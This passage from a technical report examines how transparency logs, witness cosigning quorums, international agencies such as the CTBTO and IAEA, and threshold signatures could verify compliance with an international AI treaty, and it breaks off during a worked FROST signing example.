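To tolerate f dishonest monitors, *CTng* needs at least 2f + 1 monitors, and f + 1 of them must sign, so that at least one signer is honest. The honest monitors must also be able to reach one another without relaying messages through dishonest ones. Kong and colleagues tested a prototype with 32 monitors, of which up to 8 could be faulty. The last honest monitor finished in 67 seconds, or about 35 when the logs split their data into coded pieces to save bandwidth. The test used synthetic certificates and virtual machines, so it is weak evidence of how fast monitors on different continents would finish, but a treaty could allow hours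 for the same exchange.

The monitors can also act against an operator who sends nothing. Each monitor that waits and receives nothing signs an accusation, and f + 1 accusations count as proof against the operator.

### Comparing heads under a treaty

The obstacles that stopped gossip on the web would hardly matter for a treaty. Its parties know each other's addresses, and a country that reads a rival's log has no browsing history to hide. If ten countries each sent their latest head to the other nine every day, the 90 messages, each under 200 bytes, would total less than 18 kilobytes. Even for the web, an engineer who worked on Chrome's version of the system expected, in the introductory post *Certificate Transparency*, that gossip would be more feasible among a handful of browser companies than among all their users.

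The agreement should also specify when the operator signs heads. If the operator can sign one at any time, two countries will often hold heads of different sizes and need a consistency proof to compare them. With one numbered head per day, as in *CTng*, they only have to check that their heads for a given day are identical. Signing two different heads for the same day would break the rules, even if one extended the other.

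Comparison requires at least two readers, and a treaty between the United States and China might give each log only one foreign reader. China could check that each new head from the American log was consistent with earlier ones, but it would have no other reader to compare heads with. Comparison would help only if the two countries also gave heads to third countries or an international agency.

Even if a log has many readers, its operator may still be able to isolate one of them. Dahlberg and colleagues concede that no after-the-fact gossip can protect a reader whose connections the attacker fully controls. C's inspectors inside A might be in this position if all their messages went through A's networks. Blocking the messages would look suspicious, but A holds the log's signing key, so it could instead intercept the head that B sends to the inspectors and replace it with one that matches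 theirs. The countries would therefore have to sign their messages to each other with their own keys.

A would have to maintain both versions for as long as the log ran, because they can never merge. A root hash is 44 characters, which an inspector could carry home on a piece of paper. If inspectors took one home to compare every month, A could deceive them for a month at most. The agreement could also require a country to treat the log as unverified if it has been unable to compare heads for a certain number of days, so that A would gain nothing by cutting off that country's inspectors.

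A reader that stays silent about a fork is harder to deal with. B might discover the fork and keep quiet because it is A's ally, or because it can demand something in return. When C sends its head, B can falsely reply that its own is the same. B cannot falsely accuse A of forking the log, since it would need A's signature on a second head.

Adding an honest fourth country, D, helps only if A does not know that B will stay silent. If A gives D the northern version, C and D will find the fork when they compare heads. If A knows that B will stay silent, it will give D the southern version, and C and D will have matching heads but both miss the northern run. B would then be the only country besides A to know about that run, from both its own inspectors and the log. Comparing heads cannot make up for a country that does not report what its inspectors have seen.

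Treitz and Künnemann's model includes monitors that "sleep" on a bad certificate. To address this, they tried signed receipts, in which a monitor confirms what it has seen, but they do not present these as a finished proposal. A treaty could similarly require every country to sign and circulate the head it holds each day, whether or not it has a complaint. B would then have to either visibly break the rule by sending nothing or sign a false statement that a leak or a change of government might later expose.

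## Witness cosigning, and rival states as witnesses

Countries that compare heads find a fork only after the operator has deceived someone, and only if the operator cannot block their messages. Witness cosigning moves the comparison to before readers accept a head. The operator has to send each new head to a set of witnesses, and readers accept it only when enough witnesses have signed it. If the operator cannot collect enough signatures for two versions of its log, readers will not accept the second version.

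An inspector cut off inside the monitored state can check the signatures without contacting anyone, using a list of the witnesses' public keys. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), who designed the method for such situations, describe it in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* as the first transparency mechanism that works even if the attacker controls the victim's internet access and has stolen the operator's key and several witnesses' keys.

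### What a witness checks

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification from the same family as the checkpoint format, sets out the exchange. Take the seven-entry log again. Country B runs a witness, which last signed a head of A's log when it had four entries and the root k. A has since added three entries, and sends B's witness this:

```
old 4                        the size B last signed
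l                            the consistency proof
size 7, root, A's signature  the new head
```

The witness then goes through these steps:

1. It checks that it knows the log and that A's signature on the new head is valid.
2. It compares "old 4" with its own record. If the sizes differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that A can send the right proof.
3. It hashes k and l together and checks that the result is the new root.
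4. It saves the new head in place of the old one.
5. It signs the new head together with the current time, and returns this cosignature to A.

The specification allows at most 63 hashes in a proof, or about two kilobytes. The witness needs to store only one head per log. Operators usually ask all their witnesses at once and publish the head once enough have replied. This adds less than a second in Valsorda's key lookup service.

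Suppose B has signed the northern version and A wants it to sign the southern version too. If A sends "old 4" again, B refuses because its record already has seven entries. If A sends "old 7", B checks that the two roots match, since both versions have seven entries. They differ, so B refuses again. Waiting does not help A, because the two versions can never merge. Each attempt also leaves B with two conflicting heads that A has signed.

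A witness must save a head before signing it. If B's computer signed the northern head and crashed before saving it, it would restart with a record of four entries and could then sign the southern version without detecting the conflict. The specification also requires the witness to check and save in a single step, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise return its record to a smaller size. Restoring an old backup creates the same risk, so an agreement should treat a witness that has done so as unreliable until someone has compared its record with those of the other witnesses.

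### What a cosignature asserts

A companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, gives the signature a narrow meaning. The witness states that, at the given time, the largest consistent head it had seen for this log had this root hash. It does not vouch for:

- the truth of any entry, or the existence of a record behind it
- what other witnesses have seen
- extra lines that the operator may add to the head, such as a reporting period
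- the absence of a second log under another name

B could therefore cosign A's log every day while publicly accusing A of entering false records in it. The agreement should state that cosigning does not endorse the log's contents, because a government may otherwise fear that its signature will look like approval.

A witness can also promise more than this, such as to keep a mirror of the log. Readers then have to know which promises go with which key. An international agency might use one key for heads it has only checked for consistency and another for heads whose entries its inspectors have examined. Syta and colleagues suggest a similar pair of signatures, one to confirm that a witness has seen a statement and one to confirm that the witness has validated it.

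The time in a cosignature lets readers reject old heads. Sigsum (2021), a free software project for logging signatures, describes an attack in which a log keeps giving a monitor the same head while other readers accept newer ones. The attacker then adds a malicious entry, which the monitor sees very late or never, even though neither the log nor any witness has signed anything false. With dated cosignatures, the monitor can require a head that witnesses signed recently, for example within the past day. Valsorda first left this check out of his service, then added it in about 15 lines of code. For the check to work, the operator must collect new cosignatures even when it has no new entries, and his service does this once a day. The times can also help establish when a record existed.

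### How many witnesses must sign

An honest witness will not sign both versions of a fork, but A can take the northern version to some witnesses and the southern version to others. The quorum must be large enough that any two groups of signers share at least one honest witness.

Call the number of witnesses n and the quorum q. Of the n witnesses, f are dishonest and will sign whatever A sends, perhaps because they are its allies or because A has stolen their keys. The dishonest witnesses can sign both versions, and each honest one signs at most one:

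```
cosignatures a fork needs     =  2q
cosignatures A can collect    =  2f + (n − f)  =  n + f
A cannot fork the log if         q > (n + f) / 2
```

The log also has to keep running when some witnesses do not sign. If u of them are offline or refuse, only n − u cosignatures are available, so the quorum can be no larger than that. Combining the two conditions gives:

```
(n + f) / 2  <  q  ≤  n − u
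n  >  f + 2u
```

Tolerating one more dishonest witness therefore takes one extra witness, while tolerating one more refusal takes two. Often nobody can predict whether a dishonest witness will sign everything or nothing. If each of the f dishonest witnesses might do either, u is at least f, so n must be greater than 3f. Guarding against one such witness takes four witnesses and a quorum of three.

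Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, proved the same threshold for a protocol much like the one above. Syta and colleagues explain why a smaller quorum is not enough. With f + 1 cosignatures on a head, at least one honest witness must have seen it, which may deter an attacker who needs secrecy. But a dishonest operator could still show two versions to separate groups of honest witnesses.

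The calculation assumes that all readers use the same witnesses and the same quorum. If two readers use different quorums, the sizes of the two quorums must add up to more than n + f. In Valsorda's example, a log's users accept a head with cosignatures from three of ten witnesses, so its monitors need at least eight. Three and eight make eleven, which is just enough if all ten witnesses are honest. If one is dishonest, the monitors need nine. A contributor to Sigsum's mailing list pointed out that if two countries trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log's operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

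### The monitored state as its own witness

Making every party to a treaty a witness can let a state fork its own log. If the witnesses are A, its rival B and an international agency, with a quorum of two, A can send the northern version to B and the southern version to the agency, and cosign both itself. Each version then has two cosignatures, so A has forked its log even though the other two witnesses are honest and followed the protocol. In the formula, n is 3 and f is 1, so the quorum would have to be more than two.

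B might notice that its version lacks the agency's cosignature. But a quorum of two is meant to allow for one absent witness, and A can say that the agency's server was down.

A's cosignature is worthless as a check because A already signs every head as the operator. If the treaty removes A from the set and requires both B and the agency to sign, A can no longer fork its log, even if one of the two is dishonest. But either of them can then stop readers from accepting new heads, through malice or a power cut. On Sigsum's mailing list, a user who asked about requiring every witness to sign was warned that one offline device would cause trouble at the next software release.

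Adding neutral states gives the treaty some slack:

| Witnesses | Quorum | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Missing cosignatures it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, agency | 2 of 3 | 0, so A can fork the log | 1 |
| B, agency | 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, agency, one neutral state | 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B, agency, two neutral states | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B, agency, three neutral states | 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
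| B, agency, five neutral states | 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |

With one neutral state and a quorum of two, the log keeps running when a witness is missing, but A only has to bribe one witness, who can sign the northern version with B and the southern version with the agency. A treaty should have at least two neutral states and a quorum of three, the smallest arrangement that can withstand both one dishonest witness and one missing cosignature.

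The monitors in *CTng* can use a smaller quorum, f + 1 out of 2f + 1, because they send each other every head and wait for objections before signing. If B and the agency did this, A could not fork its log even if A were the third witness and the quorum were two. But B and the agency would then depend on A being unable to delay their messages to each other, whereas witnesses that don't communicate have no such dependence.

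### What engineers have built

Syta and colleagues designed CoSi for thousands of witnesses, whose separate cosignatures would make a very long list. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree with the operator at the top. Each witness combines its own part of the signature with the parts from the witnesses below it and passes the result up. After two round trips through the tree, the operator has one signature of about 100 bytes, which also records which witnesses were absent. Each witness has its own key, unlike in schemes that split one key among several parties.

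In a test of CoSi with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds per round trip, 8,000 witnesses signed in about two seconds. The largest test had 33,000 witnesses. Adding CoSi to Google's certificate log software required changing 315 lines of code. A treaty with a dozen witnesses would not need CoSi, since Syta and colleagues consider a plain list of signatures practical for tens of witnesses or perhaps a few hundred.

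Meiklejohn and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the simpler design for small groups. Their witnesses do not communicate with each other, and the reader collects the signatures and decides whether there are enough. In a simulation on a single workstation, with delays of 100 milliseconds, a new head reached its quorum in about half a second when an eighth of the witnesses were dishonest and the rest were online 99 percent of the time. It took about three seconds when a quarter were dishonest and uptime was 90 percent, because the log often had to resend its request. Speed would hardly matter in a treaty, but uptime might, because when almost a third of the witnesses are dishonest and never reply, the paper's proof holds only if all the others are online all the time.

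Google's TrustFabric team, which develops log software, then tried to set up a working network. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, volunteers first ran the team's software on their own machines, but keeping their settings and software up to date was hard. The team later built the ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device with open hardware and software, and placed 15 with trusted custodians. Transparency.dev nevertheless counts the 15 as one "reputational unit", because TrustFabric operates them all. A thief who takes one device gains little, but a mistake by the team could affect all of them. Counting the 15 as a single witness would therefore be safest for the quorum rule.

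Today's public witnesses share lists of logs through the Witness Network project. Valsorda added his key lookup service to its test list and chose three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, with a quorum of two. Geomys is Valsorda's own organization and also runs the service. The service has the same weakness as the set of A, B and the agency, because Geomys could show one version of the log to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad, and cosign both. This matters little in a demonstration, but it shows that even a sensible designer can easily end up with such a set.

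Most of the public witnesses are still test systems. Google lists one for development and one for staging, the last stage before regular service, and is still preparing its production witness. IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency* homepage, but its production witness has no launch date. A foreign ministry would need a more secure and reliable witness than the one described in Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, which keeps its signing keys in ordinary software on an encrypted disk and sends no pager alert if it fails.

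Sigsum has witnesses in production. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes its standard policy, which relies on three witnesses, each run by a different company. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent.

Cosigning will soon reach a far larger system. Chrome is preparing a new kind of website certificate, the Merkle Tree Certificate, for which each certificate authority runs its own log. Google (2026) plans a public start in the first quarter of 2027. In April, DeBlasio (2026) outlined Chrome's plans in *Welcome to mtcs@*. A standalone certificate would need a cosignature from the authority and another from a mirror run by a different organization, though DeBlasio stressed that the details were not final.

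A rule of this kind is meant to ensure that monitors can find every certificate. It would not prevent forks, because an authority could send different versions of its log to different mirrors, but a monitor that read all the mirrors would see every version. A treaty could copy the rule only if the monitored state let other parties hold its log entries, perhaps as hashes.

### Rivals as witnesses

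Chrome also expects certificate authorities to run mirrors for each other, at least at first, because few organizations have a reason to run a log for the public good. Competitors will therefore check each other as a condition of membership. A treaty could impose the same duty on its parties, but removing a great power that neglected it would be harder than it is for Chrome to drop a company.

State B, a rival of state A, has a stronger motive than a neutral state to witness A's log carefully, because B falls behind if it limits its AI development and A secretly does not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this risk as the reason states may refuse to limit themselves without verification. B can also run its witness at home on its own computers, without placing equipment in A's data centers or relying on A's chips.

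A does not have to trust B much. B cannot add an entry to A's log or produce a false head, because it does not have A's signing key. If B signs both versions of a fork, it helps A. As a witness, B can harm A only by refusing to sign.

In a trade dispute, B might well stop cosigning until A makes concessions, then accuse A of failing to publish valid heads. The best protection is a quorum that the other witnesses can reach without B. A can also show that B has no good reason to refuse by publishing the last head that B cosigned, the new head, and the consistency proof between them, which anyone can check quickly. B may claim that it never received the new head, so A should also send it through the agency.

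If B blames a technical fault, the other parties can test its witness with a different log. Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* does this for public witnesses by submitting a small test head and checking that the witness returns a fresh, valid signature. If B signs the test head every hour but never signs A's, its server is probably not the problem.

An agreement could also make a witness's unexplained refusal a breach in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that if a monitored party refuses to cooperate, inspectors could presume it is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could define the refusal as a procedural violation. A witness may have nothing to hide, so presuming guilt would make little sense, but treating its refusal as a procedural violation would fit.

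Several witnesses might refuse to sign at once, and no quorum size can allow for every such case. Syta and colleagues discuss a device maker whose witnesses try to extort it by withholding signatures on its software updates. They suggest letting users install an update by hand with few or no cosignatures, so that the witnesses would gain little by refusing. A treaty could likewise allow heads with fewer cosignatures for a few days, perhaps with extra inspections. A could fork its log during those days. But once the full quorum resumed signing, only one version could continue, and readers of the other would find that the new heads did not extend theirs. The period would still have to be short, or A would have a reason to provoke the refusals.

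Alliances are a problem for the quorum rule because it treats witnesses as independent. Suppose seven witnesses oversee A's log, with a quorum of five: B, the agency, two neutral states and three allies of A. That quorum can withstand two dishonest witnesses. If the three allies sign two conflicting versions of the log, B and the agency complete the quorum for one, and the two neutral states complete it for the other.

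One answer is to count the three allies as a single witness, which leaves five witnesses and allows a quorum of four. Syta and colleagues propose a similar approach for a worldwide group, which they would divide into geopolitical regions. Each region would have its own threshold, and a certain number of regions would have to agree. Negotiating which states belong together would be awkward, since alliances change and few governments want a treaty to list them as another's dependent.

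Negotiators could avoid naming blocs by choosing numbers that cover the worst case. If three witnesses might sign anything for A, while B and two of its allies might all stop signing, then f and u are both 3. The treaty would need more than 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 witnesses, so at least ten, with a quorum of seven. Four of the ten would have to be independent of both blocs, and it may be hard to find four that both sides accept.

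The readers' software must also count correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834*, an entry in a Croatian database of software flaws, describes a mistake in a library that checks software signatures. A user could require confirmation from several logs, but the library did not count the confirmations by operator, so a single compromised log could satisfy the rule. The library's developers have fixed the flaw.

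If A and B both want to exceed the limits, they might also make a deal to sign each other's forks. B then becomes one more dishonest witness to A's log, but with two neutral states and a quorum of three, the agency and the neutral states can still prevent the fork. The deal would also be risky for both governments, because each would hold the other's signatures on conflicting heads, which would remain valid long after relations soured.

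A and B could avoid that risk if each kept a single unforked log, filled it with false entries and agreed not to question the other's. The witnesses would keep signing, and if the treaty had only two parties, there would be nobody outside the deal to check the entries.

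## An international agency as custodian

An international agency could serve as the outside party that a treaty between two rivals lacks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such an arrangement for the United States and China. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive selected records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

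How much harm a bad secretariat could do depends on whether it runs the log, witnesses logs that states run, or archives log heads and copies of entries.

### Running, witnessing and archiving

If the agency runs the log, country A signs each entry and submits it, and the agency adds it to the tree and signs the tree heads. A corrupt official with access to the agency's signing key could fork the log, rewrite any part that no outside copy of a tree head covers, or leave entries out. The official could not forge an entry in A's name without A's key. A could prove that an entry was missing if it had kept a signed receipt, but it would be unlikely to report an omission it had bribed the official to make.

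As a witness or an archive, the agency has less power because A signs the heads:

| The agency's job | If it is dishonest | If someone hacks it | If it has no money or its board is deadlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the log | It can fork or rewrite the log, or drop entries | A thief with the signing key can sign false heads | No state's activity enters the log |
| Witnessing | It can cosign both versions of a fork, or refuse to cosign | A thief can cosign forks | Every head lacks one cosignature |
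| Archiving | It can destroy, withhold or leak its copies | A thief can read or delete the copies | The copies end with the last delivery |

An agency that runs a log should not also witness it, but A could, because A no longer signs the heads. If A, B and two neutral states were the witnesses, with a quorum of three, neither a corrupt agency official nor a thief who had stolen the agency's key could fork the log, even with A's help.

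Two agencies in Vienna already collect sensitive data from states, under opposite rules about who may see it.

### The test-ban data center

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The organization had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025. The treaty has 187 signatories but is not in force, because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory commission operates the network in the meantime.

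Slides from an American weapons laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), describe how the stations sign their data:

1. A security token, a small device made to protect secret keys, generates the station's key pair.
2. The operator registers the public key through the secretariat's online portal.
3. The station attaches a signature to each frame, or block, of data and sends it to the International Data Centre in Vienna.
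4. The center checks the signature, and does not use the data to detect explosions if the check fails.
5. Member states receive the data too, and their own national centers can repeat the check.

The method is still in use. In April 2026 the CTBTO ran a course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on generating keys and requesting certificates for them.

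If staff in Vienna altered an Australian station's readings to hide an explosion, the station's signature would no longer match, and any state that checked would notice. They could withhold the data instead, but that would leave a gap, and stations in other countries would probably have recorded the same shock. Draelos recommended public-key signatures for treaties with many parties in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*. They suit such treaties because a state can check a signature without gaining the ability to forge one.

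The CTBTO web page *International Data Centre* stresses that "the data belong to the Member States". Every signatory has a right to all the raw data and to the center's analysis. The center sends out its first automatic list of events about an hour after they happen, and an analyst-reviewed version within two days. But the states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

States still depend on the agency in some ways. Station operators register their keys through the secretariat, so a corrupt official might be able to substitute a false key unless states kept their own copies of the keys and compared them. Some states also have no national center to check anything. Since 2022 the agency has helped 17 of them set up or revive one.

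Signatures also cannot show that a station measured the right thing. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* therefore requires host states to let the secretariat check the equipment and communication links. According to the Sandia slides, the equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports intruders, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. Analysts could not make the same comparison for an AI data center, because no other site would record its training runs.

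### The IAEA's confidential files

As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, which let it check that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons (IAEA, 2025). In 2024, its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA.

States tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material they hold and how much of it they move, use or produce. Many have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, forbids it to publish what it learns or pass it to other states. Staff may see the information if their work requires it, and the agency may give specific details to its 35-state Board of Governors. It may publish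 summaries of a state's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the state agrees.

The standard agreement allows a state to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine it there. This is a precedent for the AI proposals that leave the original records with the monitored state.

| | CTBTO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the original data | All signatories | Agency staff who need it, and in part the board |
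| Who judges whether a state broke the rules | Each state | The board |
| Who could tell if the agency altered a record | Any state that checked the station's signature | Only the state that supplied it |

A state that relies on the IAEA to monitor its rival must therefore trust the agency's account of the rival's declarations. The CTBTO can be more open because seismic waves cross borders anyway, so a state reveals little by sharing recordings of them. Records of AI training are more like nuclear declarations, since they may contain secrets worth stealing.

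An AI agency could combine the two models. It could keep each state's declarations confidential, enter a hash of each one (mixed with a secret random number) in a log, and send the log's heads to every member. If a dispute arose years later and the board opened a declaration, members could check that it was the one the agency had logged.

### The case for giving an agency everything

Someone who favored sole custody could argue as follows:

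- Both rivals trust the agency more than they trust each other.
- The agency can protect the records.
- It will speak up when records conflict.
- It will outlast the rivals' disputes.

If all this is true, giving copies to other states only adds expense and increases the risk of leaks. The agencies' history supports some of these premises better than others.

### Trust

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thinks the world trusts his agency more than it trusts governments, according to the headline of a June 2026 interview (Rzeczpospolita, *Szef MAEA o Zaporożu*, 2026). That month, France, Germany, Britain and the United States praised the agency's work as independent and impartial in a statement to its board (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

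At the same meeting, Russia, China and Iran jointly called Grossi's report on Iran legally invalid. But in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*, Russia's envoy, Ulyanov (2026), welcomed Grossi's effort to be objective. He mainly objected that Western states could use their majority on the board to pass a resolution against Iran. So a state may trust an agency's staff to collect data but reject how its board uses the data.

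Joint control could be even worse than a hostile majority. On a board where the United States and China had equal votes, either could block a finding against itself. The test-ban treaty avoids this by giving its future Executive Council 51 members and requiring a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, for important decisions (CTBTO, 2023). Blocking a decision therefore takes at least 18 states. Whatever its voting rules, an AI agency should be able to cosign heads and circulate them without a vote.

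Rival states also have reason to fear each other's spies within an agency. In March 1999, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had secretly used a UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Even so, the United States, China and Russia all host monitoring stations for the nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO). They seem willing to let an agency collect data on their territory when every state can check the data, but giving an agency sole custody of logs would require more trust.

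### Break-ins and leaks

Governments and hackers have repeatedly targeted international inspection agencies. In 2012 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that hackers had stolen experts' contact details from an old server. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment inside for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. In June 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that Iranian authorities had obtained confidential IAEA documents some years earlier.

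The Iranian case is especially worrying for a custodian because the state under inspection had the inspectors' papers. From these it might learn which discrepancies the inspectors had noticed and which they had missed. An agency that held full AI records would also attract thieves who wanted the technology and had no interest in the treaty.

Stolen log heads would be of little use to anyone. A stolen signing key would be a serious problem if the agency ran the log without witnesses, but a much smaller one if the agency were one of several witnesses. The history of break-ins is therefore a reason to keep full records out of the agency, but not log heads.

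### Speaking up

The IAEA has a good record of reporting discrepancies once it finds them. In 1992 it analyzed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Its board found North Korea in non-compliance the following year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq declared but missed the country's secret weapons program. It uncovered the program only in 1991, after the Gulf War, and then reported Iraq to the Security Council, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). An agency that holds an accurate log would likewise miss data centers that never appear in it.

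The IAEA has also been frank about what it does not know. Its inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites after the attacks on them in June 2025. In June 2026, Grossi told the board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

None of these cases involved a great power. The non-proliferation treaty recognizes the United States, China and Russia as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept safeguards only on civilian facilities they choose to offer. The IAEA has therefore never had to accuse one of them of hiding a weapons program, and its record with Iraq or North Korea is weak evidence that an AI agency would confront the United States or China.

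A treaty could make it easier to accuse a superpower by leaving the agency less discretion. The test-ban treaty requires its secretariat to tell the Executive Council promptly about problems it cannot resolve with the state concerned. An AI agency's software could go further and send any two conflicting log heads to every party as soon as it detected them, so nobody in the agency would have to decide whether to make the accusation. This would not help if the agency was the only custodian and someone had disabled the software.

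### Money and wars

An AI agency's largest funders would probably also be the states it watched most closely. The United States and China together owe 45 percent of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026, Grossi warned that the IAEA could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid their contributions, according to the European Union's statement to the board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

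Other agencies have similar funding trouble. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected 84.3 percent of the dollar portion of that year's dues, down from 95.4 percent a year earlier, and its members froze its 2026 budget at $139.3 million. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work in Syria.

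A member of the IAEA loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its dues, and the test-ban treaty has almost the same rule. A state could therefore stop paying in the middle of a dispute and keep voting for nearly two years. The IAEA also relies on voluntary contributions, which can give donors influence over its priorities.

Witnessing costs much less than inspecting. The parties could pay for several years of cosigning in advance, so that it would continue even if the agency had to send its inspectors home.

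Disputes can also cut an agency off from new information. North Korea has not admitted IAEA inspectors since April 2009, and the agency has reported on its nuclear sites from satellite images, according to Hiroshima for Peace. In Iran, the agency stopped all inspections in February 2026 because of the war. By mid-September it had carried out only one more, at the Bushehr power plant, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

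But the agency kept the information it already had, including its estimate from 13 June 2025 that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). An agency that archived log heads would likewise keep every head it received before a dispute, whereas Iran's camera recordings stayed in the country.

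### Sole holder or one of several

Suppose an agency holds the only foreign copies of A's log heads and runs out of money in August. If it stops collecting heads until January, A can rewrite nearly five months of its log without detection. A therefore has a reason to withhold its dues if it is one of the agency's main funders. A would gain nothing from the agency's closure if B and two neutral states had been receiving the same heads.

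Sharing the heads also limits the damage from the other failures. If a hacker deletes the agency's copies, the states still have theirs. If an official hides a fork, B can find it by comparing heads with a neutral state. Sole custody requires the agency to be trusted, secure, outspoken and solvent, and recent experience gives little reason to expect any agency to be all four.

The agency should still be one of the holders. B might hide a fork in exchange for a favor from A, but an agency whose purpose is verification has less to gain from hiding one. Small countries without the staff to run their own witness could also rely on the agency.

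The argument for several holders does not extend to the original records, which could stay in the monitored state for inspectors to examine there.

The CTBTO comes closest to a test of shared custody, and its network has gathered about 30 years of data even though the test-ban treaty never came into force. There is no well-known case of its staff altering data, but this may be because states could have caught them or because nobody wanted to try. The evidence that sharing prevents tampering is therefore weak, but sharing log heads takes so little effort that negotiators would need a strong reason to leave it out of a treaty.

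## Splitting the signing key among several parties

A thief who copies an agency's secret key can sign anything the agency could sign. If the key is divided into shares held in different places, the thief must steal from several holders. The parties to a treaty could also share one key. For example, country A could still run its own log, but readers would accept a head only if it was signed with a joint key. A's rival B, an international agency and a neutral state would each hold one share of that key, and any two of them could sign.

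### Any two points fix a line

Adi Shamir's method of secret sharing relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Say the secret key is the number 10. A dealer picks a random slope, 6, draws the line y = 10 + 6x, and gives each party one point on it:

```
B                  x = 1     y = 16
the agency         x = 2     y = 22
the neutral state  x = 3     y = 28
```

If B and the agency compare points, they see that the line rises by 6 at each step, so its height at x = 0 is 10. Any other pair of holders would find the same line. B alone has only one point, and a line through it could have any height at x = 0. Real schemes use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

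This method works well for backups but badly for signing. To sign each log head, the holders would have to combine two shares on one computer, and whoever controlled that computer could keep the key. The dealer, who split the key into shares, has also known it from the start.

### Signing without assembling the key

In a threshold signature scheme, the holders sign together without ever assembling the key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues specify one such scheme, FROST, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591. They leave open how the holders get their shares and spell out only the method with a dealer, who must delete the key afterward. Rival states would hardly trust a dealer, so they would want to generate the key jointly. In the usual way of doing this, each party draws a secret line of its own and deals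 out points on it:

| Who draws the line | Secret line | Point for B | Point for the agency | Point for the neutral state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The agency | 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| The neutral state | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Sum | 10 + 6x | 16 | 22 | 28 |

Each party adds up the points it received. The sums are the same shares as before, but now nobody has seen the line they lie on or knows that the key is 10.

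A party could sabotage this by dealing out points that do not lie on one line. Connolly and colleagues describe a check against a dishonest dealer, which each party could apply to the others here. For each number that defines the line, the dealer publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the number without revealing it. The holders confirm that they have all received the same commitments, and then each holder tests its own point against them.

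To sign a head, a coordinator picks two holders, say B and the agency, and the protocol runs in two rounds:

1. Each signer draws two random numbers and sends the coordinator a commitment to each.
2. The coordinator sends both signers the head and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer hashes the combined commitments, the joint public key and the head to get a number, c. From c, its share and its random numbers, it computes a partial signature.
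4. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures and checks the result against the joint public key.

Suppose c is 7, B's two random numbers combine to 4, and the agency's combine to 5. Each share also gets a weight that depends on who is signing. For B and the agency, the weights are 2 and −1, because 2 × 16 − 22 = 10.

```
B's part                     4 + ( 2 × 16 × 7)  =   228
the agency's part            5 + (−1 × 22 × 7)  =  −149
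sum                                                  79

one signer with the whole key    9 + (10 × 7)   =    79
```

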